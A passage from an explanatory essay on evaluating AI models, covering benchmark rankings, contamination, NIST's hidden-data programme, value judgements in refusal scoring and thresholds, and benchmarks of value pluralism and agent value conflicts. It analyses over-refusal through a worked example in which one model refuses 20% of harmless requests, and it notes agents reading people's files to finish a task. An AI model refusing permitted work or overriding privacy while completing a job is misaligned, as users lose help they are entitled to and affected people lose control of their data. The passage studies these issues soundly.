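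His explanation is that the useful part of a benchmark is its ranking of models, and rankings turned out to be much more stable than scores. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet by the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Hardt's group went further with *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. People had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, whereas the researchers selected ImageNot's pictures from the web by their captions alone. When they trained the best-known models of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data, the ranking was exactly the same as on ImageNet.

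Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. In the mixed model that NIST recommends, a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. If a new test raises the difficulty by 0.6 for every model, one that scored 80% falls to 69% and one that scored 76% falls to 63%. Both scores drop by more than ten points and the order stays the same. Random mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If a share *e* of the answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong, a model with a true accuracy of *p* scores

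*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

As long as *e* is below one half, the more accurate model still comes first on average. With 10% wrong answers, for example, an accuracy of 80% becomes 74% and one of 76% becomes 70.8%. Hardt's group has proved that when only unreliable annotators are available, it is better to rank models using one label for each of many examples than several labels for each of a few.

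Both calculations assume that the change affects all models alike. This was reasonable for ImageNet, where everyone trained on the same images, but developers of language models use different data and keep most of it secret. Hardt therefore considers unequal preparation a serious threat to today's rankings (see the last row of the table above).

When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a new model can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose models are ranked by how many rivals they beat, added up over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of the tasks, so A ranks first. Then a weak model, W, joins. It comes last on the three tasks A won, but between B and A on the other two. A now has 3 × 2 = 6 wins and B has 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed.

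Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models using different combinations of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and in one comparison almost 60 of 70 rankings of the top models differed from each other. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found milder effects from changing the mix of subjects. A model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean, which was enough to reverse the order of some pairs of models even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

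Hardt's defence is convincing for researchers who want to know which of two methods works better, but anyone deciding whether a model is good enough still needs evidence of predictive validity. Koyejo compares the first use to a compass and the second to a certificate. Mistakes in the second use are more serious, because a regulator that trusts a bad test exposes other people to harm, whereas a research team usually wastes its own time. Many tests are becoming less useful even for comparison. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which Koyejo cites, found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

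### Remedies and their costs

Developers can check for contamination before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can catch paraphrases that a plain text search would miss. But only the developer or an outside auditor with access to the training data can do it, and it doesn't stop anyone from training on the same type of task.

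Hardt prefers to correct for unequal preparation by preparing every model equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models identical training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Rankings that had contradicted each other then largely agreed, and within a family of related models the agreement was nearly perfect. But evaluators need suitable training data and permission to train the model, which companies may refuse. Wang and Heckel found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. Their own method needs only one question with a known answer, and its results varied by less than a point. Both methods measure how good a model could become at a task, but most customers will use the model as supplied.

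Evaluators can also keep replacing the questions with new ones that current models fail. This makes memorisation less useful, but it is expensive and makes results from different editions hard to compare. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

The remaining option is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers never see. Organisations with unpublished data can submit it with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores and their uncertainty on a leaderboard. The programme started with three tasks, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. Its first results came from a single model. NIST hopes to expand the programme to hundreds of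 tasks.

Keeping the test data secret prevents outside researchers from looking for errors in the answer keys or judging whether the questions fit the name of the test. They have to trust NIST and whoever supplied the data. If developers can submit new versions repeatedly, the leaderboard will gradually reveal information about the hidden data, so NIST may have to limit submissions or replace the data. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Participants receive a specification of each task, so a developer who never sees the genomics data can still train a model for that kind of genomics problem.

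## Where do value judgements enter a test?

NIST began its testing programme with three tasks because someone judged them worth measuring. Philosophers of science study such judgements and have found them in parts of research that look purely technical. Even when a test of an AI model has nothing to do with morality, people make value judgements in choosing what to test, defining the terms, writing the answer key, combining the results into one score, and deciding which score calls for action.

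### What to test, and what counts as a right answer

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, so the needs of schools influenced which abilities it covered. Later psychologists tried to avoid such choices by defining intelligence statistically, as the general factor behind people's results on many tasks. But that factor may change with the set of tasks, which someone still has to choose. The same applies to an index that combines many AI benchmarks.

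Unlike SuperGLUE, the later language benchmark HELM tests whether a model can detect toxic comments, and its builders describe their choice of tasks as a judgement about what matters to society. Leaving something out is also a choice, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask why popular image benchmarks don't penalise models that fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see.

Words such as "harmful", "helpful" and "safe" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling people open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them. Suppose a user asks how to take an illegal drug with less risk. One evaluator may call an answer harmful because it assists drug use, while another calls a refusal harmful because the user may get hurt. They could agree about everything the user will do next and still disagree about which response is harmful.

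Experts can disagree about labels in the natural sciences too. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, for two years and mounted samples of the rats' livers on slides. By 1990, pathologists had evaluated the slides from the female rats three times and reported different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists on the last team settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline case as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous and may cause unnecessary costs for industry, while counting none may put the public at risk.

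People who grade a model's answers have the same problem. Suppose one model gives 20 clearly harmful answers and 10 borderline ones, and another gives 15 clearly harmful answers and 30 borderline ones. The second model does better if the graders count borderline answers as harmless (15 harmful answers against 20), but the first does better if they count them as harmful (30 against 45). Hiding the models' names keeps graders from favouring one of them, but they still have to decide how to count borderline answers.

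### How a single score combines two kinds of mistake

Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% and 4%. (Real models show a similar trade-off.) If 1% of requests are harmful, 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,980 | 396 |

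A answers 8 fewer harmful requests and refuses 1,584 more harmless ones. It is therefore better only if answering a harmful request is at least 1,584/8 = 198 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The general formula for this break-even ratio is

(share of harmless requests/share of harmful requests) × (difference in refusals of harmless requests/difference in refusals of harmful requests),

which here is 99 × 16/8 = 198. If 10% of requests were harmful, the ratio would be only 18.

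Once evaluators have defined "harmful", they can measure the refusal rates and the share of harmful requests. These data don't show how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one. Someone has to judge that by comparing, for example, a patient who gets no answer about a medicine with a stranger who gets hurt because a model gave somebody instructions. The calculation also treats all harmful requests as equally bad, although helping with an insult is much less serious than helping with a weapon, so a real decision would need several such comparisons.

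A benchmark with a single score contains a ratio of this kind even if its builders never thought about one. If harmful and harmless requests each count for half of the score, A gets 89% and B gets 93%. If 1% of requests in real use are harmful, one percentage point on the harmful half corresponds to 1 request in 10,000, and one point on the harmless half corresponds to 99 in 10,000. Equal weights therefore count answering a harmful request as 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If the builders instead average five sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, the ratio rises to 495 and A scores higher than B, 95% to 91%.

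Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that no leaderboard is free of values. Evaluators can report the two refusal rates separately, which leaves readers to decide how to weigh them but makes the models harder to rank.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even people who agree on the definitions and the weights have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision makes value judgements part of science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

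Recall the AI agent whose true success rate had a 74% probability of being above 25%, its developer's danger level. Let *p* be this probability, and suppose that treating a dangerous agent as safe is *k* times as bad as treating a safe agent as dangerous. The expected cost is *p* × *k* for treating the agent as safe and 1 − *p* for treating it as dangerous. The developer should therefore treat it as dangerous if

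*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 9%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, it rises to 75%.

Douglas points out that researchers take inductive risks long before they accept or reject a conclusion, for example when they choose a statistical method. Evaluators who follow the usual conventions accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. These conventions suit researchers who want to avoid announcing a false discovery. But in a test of whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, missing a real increase may be the worse mistake. A larger test can reduce both risks, but it costs more. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer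 study with 200 rats.

Inductive risk also matters when no one is about to make a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a competition to predict people's life outcomes, in which even the best models did poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to improve their policies. If researchers wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend public money on algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help. After weighing both risks, Freiesleben and Zezulka think it reasonable to treat the poor scores as an important warning about such algorithms.

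### Could evaluators report only probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine show that it is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for vets to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for doctors to inoculate children. No single decision to accept or reject the batch would suit both uses, but vets and doctors could each use the reported probability to make their own decision.

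This advice suits the refusal example. The evaluator can publish the refusal rates with their uncertainty, and a homework service for children and a team of security researchers can each apply their own ratio.

It works less well for thresholds. The 74% is the probability that the agent is above a threshold of 25%, which someone had to choose. To choose it sensibly, the developer would need to know how much harm to expect from agents at different levels of ability. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), limits on risk would be ideal in theory, but estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable for decisions. Developers could instead decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set limits on capabilities. A figure such as 25% would then rest on a rough estimate of harm and on someone's view of how much harm is acceptable, although it looks purely technical. *How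 to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), which adapts methods from the financial industry, makes this view explicit. Its procedure starts with the application's risks and how much risk the stakeholders will tolerate, and uses statistics only after that.

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious objections to his view. In practice, an evaluator has to stop checking at some point and write down a number, and it makes sense to check for longer when more is at stake.

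Douglas objects on more practical grounds that people who read a report can't correct for choices they don't know about, such as how the graders treated borderline answers. They also tend to take a scientist's word as authoritative, so a mistake can do damage even if the scientist left the final decision to someone else. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Evaluators can follow Jeffrey's advice for the final result. For earlier choices, they can at least report how the result would change if they had chosen differently.

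### Claims that mix fact and value

Unlimited evidence would eliminate inductive risk, but the evaluators in the drug example would still disagree about what is harmful. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a statement such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. "Model A gives fewer harmful answers than model B" is also a mixed claim.

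One way to remove the value judgement is to put the definition into an "if" clause, as in "If harmful answers are those that help someone break the law, A gives fewer of them than B." This approach is based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel. People can test the claim without accepting the definition. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to test, and that similar choices come up throughout a study. She also doesn't want to leave all these choices to philosophers or politicians, because researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

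She is right that an "if" clause doesn't remove the choice. But it at least shows readers which definition the evaluators used, unlike a headline about "harmful answers".

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they are making value judgements. She recommends that researchers state their value assumptions, check whether the result holds under rival assumptions, and consult the people concerned if it doesn't. Britain's statistics office held such a consultation between 2010 and 2012, asking the public what a measure of national well-being should include.

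For models A and B, the check on rival assumptions may be enough. If one person thinks answering a harmful request is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and another thinks it is 100 times as bad, both should prefer B. They would need to settle their disagreement only if their ratios fell on opposite sides of 198.

### Can ethics be benchmarked?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can show whether a model is ethical. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Scoring a model by how closely it matches the players' choices would only measure its agreement with what people say they prefer. Showing what the car ought to do would also take a moral argument. LaCroix and Luccioni also think it is a mistake to look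 for the right answer to such dilemmas, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between moral theories.

LaCroix and Luccioni then turn to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. They argue that because a benchmark needs correct answers, a benchmark of ethics assumes moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true whatever anyone thinks of them. In their view, it also assumes that people can find out which claims are true. Some philosophers hold instead that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and can't be true or false, and others hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if realism is correct, a model will meet endless rare situations that its training data and tests leave out, and its mistakes there could do serious harm.

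The criticism of the Moral Machine is sound, but the general conclusion goes too far. A test doesn't need facts that are independent of what people think. Spelling is a convention, for example, and a spelling test still has an answer key. Rare situations also cause trouble in tests of driving and medicine. They are a good reason to distrust a high score, but they don't make testing impossible.

LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers stop calling models ethical and instead say that a model aligns with certain values in a certain context, and they kept this emphasis on values in the published version of the paper (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025). Evaluators can test whether a model aligns with certain values, but they can't learn from the result whether those values are good. In one of the paper's examples, buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers. Such a car could align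 perfectly with its buyers' values and still do the wrong thing when it should swerve into a barrier to spare five pedestrians.

### Does admitting values make evaluation arbitrary?

Evaluators can let values into a test without letting them decide everything, which limits a developer's freedom to choose values that make its own model win. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence we need, but not to count as evidence themselves. For example, wanting model B to be safe is no reason to report that it answered five harmful requests when it answered ten. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li similarly hold that once researchers have chosen the tasks and the standards of evidence, only considerations of truth should decide the results.

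Evaluators who state their values also give other people something specific to challenge. Someone who sets the ratio at 500 has to defend refusing up to 500 harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer, and a doctor whose patients rely on the model may have good arguments against it. An evaluator who just averages the two halves of the test implicitly uses a ratio of 99, but readers can't dispute it until someone works it out. Rudner wrote that leaving such judgements to intuition and habit leaves part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li therefore want benchmark builders to discuss these choices in their documentation.

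Disclosing the ratio only after the test works poorly. Once A's developer knows both models' refusal rates, it can calculate that any ratio above 198 makes A the winner, and then announce that 200 is right. The comparison would be harder to manipulate if the developer had to publish the ratio before the test and both refusal rates afterwards, so that critics could redo the calculation with their own ratio.

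## Which human values should a test cover, and who decides?

A developer can publish, before a test, the ratio it uses to weigh answering a harmful request against refusing a harmless one. Critics may reply that it should also have considered privacy, fairness or the user's independence. To answer them, evaluators need an account of which values matter and a defensible way to choose between rival accounts.

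### Six accounts of basic values

Suppose a woman asks a model whether to give up her job to look after her father, who has dementia. Evaluators who start from different accounts would check different things:

| Account | What a test would check |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Whether the answer favours benevolence and tradition or achievement and self-direction |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Which moral concerns the answer raises, such as care for the father or loyalty to the family |
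| Central capabilities | Whether the advice leaves both of them able to stay healthy, see other people and make their own choices |
| Well-being | Whether the two of them are better off some months later |
| Overlapping consensus | Whether people of different religions and philosophies could accept the reasons given |
| Human rights | Whether the advice respects both people's rights, for instance by not suggesting that she lock him in |

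The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. He and others have tested this pattern in many countries, so evaluators have a lot of human data to compare models with. But Schwartz set out to describe what motivates people, and his list includes power and pleasure, so a high score on power is not in itself a good or bad result for a model.

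Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, deals specifically with moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. It is useful to evaluators who think only of harm and fairness, because many people also care about loyalty or sanctity. Evaluators can't determine from the theory how much weight these concerns deserve.

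The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks what people are able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play, and control over one's environment, and argues that a just society secures a minimum of each for everyone. Looking at capabilities avoids a problem with asking people whether they are satisfied, since someone who was never allowed to study may have learned not to want to. Critics object that Nussbaum wrote the list herself. The economist Amartya Sen, who pioneered the capability approach, declined to endorse a fixed list and wanted public discussion to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum also wrote for governments, and it's unclear how much of a government's duty applies to a chatbot.

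Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Theories of flourishing, which go back to Aristotle, are closest to the last kind. All these theories are appealing because they let evaluators judge a model by how its users' lives go. But their proponents disagree about an AI companion that makes a lonely man happy and leaves him with no human friends. A hedonist may approve, a desire theorist will ask what he would want if he were well informed, and an objective-list theorist will count the lost friendships against it. Evaluators who test for behaviour that is good for users, as in ImpactBench,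 have to take a side in such cases.

John Rawls looked for political principles that people could share despite such disagreements. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist, for example, may all support freedom of religion, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and a test based on one would not require anyone to give up their worldview. However, he meant the idea for the basic institutions of a democracy, so it offers little help with the woman's question. He also counted only "reasonable" worldviews, so someone would still have to decide which ones are reasonable.

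One advantage of basing a test on human rights is that governments have already negotiated a list. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, eight abstained and none voted against it, and many of its rights are now in binding treaties. A test based on these rights can also draw on decades of court decisions. But rights set only a minimum, and advice can be bad without violating anyone's rights. Rights also conflict, as when one person's free expression exposes another's private life.

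### Why surveys do not settle the matter

An obvious way to choose between these accounts is to ask people what they value. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, explain what such a survey leaves out by distinguishing two problems. The value problem is to predict, for a moral question *q*, how a population *π* would divide between the possible judgements *j*:

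*P*(*j* | *q*, *π*).

The norm problem is to judge a case under a moral theory *T* and justify the judgement by validly deriving it from *T*'s principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model could predict a population's answers perfectly without being able to justify any of them. It could also reason correctly from a theory that most of the population rejects.

People who care about harm can still reach very different verdicts. For example, a hospital might be able to prevent many illnesses by giving researchers a patient's records without asking her. A utilitarian adds up the harms and benefits to everyone and may tell the hospital to go ahead. A Kantian objects that this uses the patient merely as a means, however many people benefit. A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate doctor would do, which might be to visit the patient and explain. All three could get the same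 high score for "care" on a Moral Foundations questionnaire. Fairness is just as ambiguous, because it can mean equal shares, shares according to need or contribution, or a fair procedure.

Kierans and colleagues think such questionnaires lack construct validity as measures of moral reasoning. One benchmark they criticise defines moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scores models by how their answers match the moral foundations.

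Solving the norm problem wouldn't settle which values to test either, because a model can derive a flawless utilitarian verdict without showing that utilitarianism is correct. Surveys can't settle the question, since majorities can be wrong, as they were in societies that accepted slavery. But surveys are still useful evidence because they can reveal that a proposed list omits something many people care about, or that experts have mistaken their own views for common sense.

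### Who should decide?

Recent value benchmarks differ widely in who chose the values they test. Developers know their systems best and answer for the consequences, but they benefit when their own model does well. Experts can notice confusions that others miss, and some teams hire psychologists to review every item or philosophers to write rubrics. But knowing a lot about values does not give anyone the authority to choose them for other people. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, but it can ignore a minority that bears most of the harm. Affected groups often know about harms that nobody else has noticed, as disabled people did with the word "inspirational". But a general-purpose model affects almost everyone in some way, and members of a group disagree with each other.

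Voting has a further difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways to answer a question about a dangerous drug:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
| 2 | Partial answer | Refusal | Full answer |
| 3 | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer |

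The third group would rather have a refusal, but thinks half an answer is more dangerous than a complete one. Two of the three groups therefore prefer a full answer to a partial one, two prefer a partial answer to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whichever answer the evaluators put in the key, two thirds of the people would have preferred a particular alternative. If the organisers hold two votes in a row, they can also choose the winner by choosing the order. If the full answer faces the partial one first, it wins and then loses to refusal. If the partial answer faces refusal first, it wins and then loses to the full answer.

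Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if people may rank three or more options in any order, every method of combining their rankings into a single ranking violates at least one of three modest conditions: that it follows unanimous preferences, that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person always gets their way. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also asking how strongly people feel, but then they have to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

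Test designers can also report the scores separately instead of choosing a winner. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls this a multi-objective benchmark. One model is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

Another option is to let members of the public deliberate and decide. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group hears evidence from several sides and discusses it before voting. People may change their minds for good reasons, and those outside AI companies get a say. However, assemblies are expensive, and the organisers still choose the questions and witnesses. Online consultations reach more people but involve less discussion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's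 proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the results.

Different groups are suited to different parts of the decision. People affected by a model are good at identifying harms, experts at turning those harms into test items, and members of the public who deliberate together at weighing one group's losses against another's gains. A developer or regulator must still make the final decision, but it can publish what these groups recommended and explain any departure from their advice.

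### Three ways to be pluralistic

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which can conflict and which can't all be reduced to one. A test builder who agrees, or who merely accepts that people will keep disagreeing, may not want a single correct answer at all. Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
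- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone requests it, such as a religion, a philosophy or a set of priorities.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The scoring rule can reward or punish such pluralism. Say 60% of people think it is wrong for parents to read a teenager's messages and 40% think it is acceptable. One model always gives the majority's answer, and another gives each answer as often as people do:

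| | Always the majority answer | Matches the split |
|---|---|---|
| Score against a majority answer key | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of agreeing with a random person | 60% | 52% |
| Error in the share of each answer | 40 points | 0 |

If the answer key uses the majority view, the model that represents the population perfectly scores much worse. Representing the population doesn't make it the better adviser, though, because a parent who asks for advice would get one of the views at random. Matching the split is useful for simulating a survey, but for advice it would usually be better to explain both views (Overton pluralism) or to work from the parent's own values (steerable pluralism).

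Sorensen and colleagues warn that an Overton-pluralistic model may present a false balance between well-supported and poorly supported views, and that a distributionally pluralistic model will repeat harmful opinions if they are common. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a steerable model should not adopt.

### Do models cover the range of views?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let members of the public define the range of reasonable views. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, participants wrote down their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered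 a viewpoint if the group's average rating for its answer was at least 4.

On average over 60 questions, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The score depends on how much each viewpoint counts. On gun control, participants held six views. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 33%, if all views count equally, and 66% if they count by their number of supporters. Equal counting protects small minorities, but it makes the score depend on how the algorithm groups participants. If it had split the supporters of stricter laws into two groups, the same answer could have scored 3/7, or 43%. About 60 people answered each question, so a view with 5% support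 reflects the ratings of only about three.

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore recommend also measuring validity, the share of the model's listed views that people hold. If people hold five views and a model lists four of them plus four that nobody holds, its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%.

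The range of viewpoints a model covers also depends on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' free-form answers with claims from real online discussions, and reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user reveals a belief. A test with only neutrally worded questions would not detect this drop.

### Can users steer a model towards their own values?

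In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick which of two answers to a question suits a particular person. They combined preferences about style with 18 value profiles built from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in over 100 countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given a full profile of about 200 statements, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements.

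Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant information. Still, the low score with full profiles suggests the models had trouble finding what mattered in a long description. When a user's values and style preferences pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow the style preferences.

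Training can make a model harder to steer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

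Dierking and colleagues don't claim that commercial models have lost as much, because developers train those models on many values at once. But their experiment gives evaluators a reason to test a model's default and its steerability separately. A recipe assistant may reasonably suggest meat by default, as long as it stops when the user says she is vegan.

More steerability isn't always better. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that Claude-4 and Phi-4 changed their responses relatively little when instructed to embrace or reject particular values, while Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5 changed theirs a lot, even towards rejecting benevolence. A novelist who needs a convincing villain would prefer Grok-4 or Gemini-2.5, while a parent might prefer Claude-4 or Phi-4. A steerable model may also be inaccurate. If told to answer as an elderly farmer, it may produce a stereotype, so Wu and Bodhwani want evaluators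 to compare its answers with those of real people and to include questions on which the groups hardly differ.

### Do models match how people divide?

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests distributional pluralism using 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had an average of about 32 human judgements each. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the shares of model and human judgements that called the behaviour acceptable.

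The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, GPT models differed from people by about 34 percentage points, often because they kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". With 32 answers on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. The models also mentioned a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

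This comparison is a little unfair, because one person who judged the same dilemma 32 times would repeat herself too. But a single person doesn't advise millions of others, and if many people take their dilemmas to the same few models, they will hear less variety than they would from their friends. Reddit users are also not a representative sample, so the exact figures are weak evidence about people in general.

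Models' responses also vary less than people's on other tasks. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that leading general-purpose models predict people's average responses fairly well but reproduce only 53–70% of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the responses vary. Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, reproduced 93%. On the three open-ended tasks in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), models' responses covered only part of the human range and clustered near its centre.

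Post-training may explain part of this, because it can turn a modest majority among the people who rate answers into a near-certain answer from the model. In the formula Dierking and colleagues use, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*β* × reward), where *β* is larger when training pushes the model harder towards high rewards. If developers learn the rewards from people's choices in the usual way, a preference of 60 to 40 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.5^*β*. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before this training then gives the majority answer 60% of the time when *β* is 1, 88% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 10.

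A model can match a population's overall opinions exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' figures correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 points about each group. Evaluators therefore have to specify whose opinions a model should match before they can test whether it does. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible studies that tested Overton pluralism within particular countries or subgroups.

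### What agents do when values conflict

A model may endorse privacy in an answer and then read through someone's files to finish a job. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what agents do. The researchers used AI to create 394 simulated environments, such as workplaces, with working tools, and human psychologists checked each one. The benchmark's 4,335 tasks cover 332 values from 28 psychological inventories. In each task two values conflict, but the instructions don't mention the conflict. An LLM judge reads the record of the agent's actions and scores how far they served each value.

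The 14 models had similar priorities. On an inventory of life values, loyalty to family averaged 7.5 on a ten-point scale and privacy averaged 3.6. Privacy was among the bottom two of the 14 values for every model. When Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions, their priorities differed from those they had shown as agents.

The similarity between models could partly come from the tasks. If most tasks that involve privacy also require the agent to look up personal records, every competent agent will score low on privacy. Dong and colleagues checked that each task allowed behaviour on both sides, but one side could still be easier than the other.

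They also ran three models in different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. On a scale of closed-mindedness, GPT-5.4 fell from 6.0 to 3.3 when it moved from a basic harness to Codex, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 4.2 to 7.7. Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. This exaggerates the harness's relative effect, because they compare changes on single values with differences between models' averages over many values, which are naturally smaller. Models also differ widely on single values. In the basic harness, Grok 4.20 scored 3.3 on purity and Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.4. Evaluators should still test an agent's values in the harness that customers will use.

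### A benchmark with "universal values"

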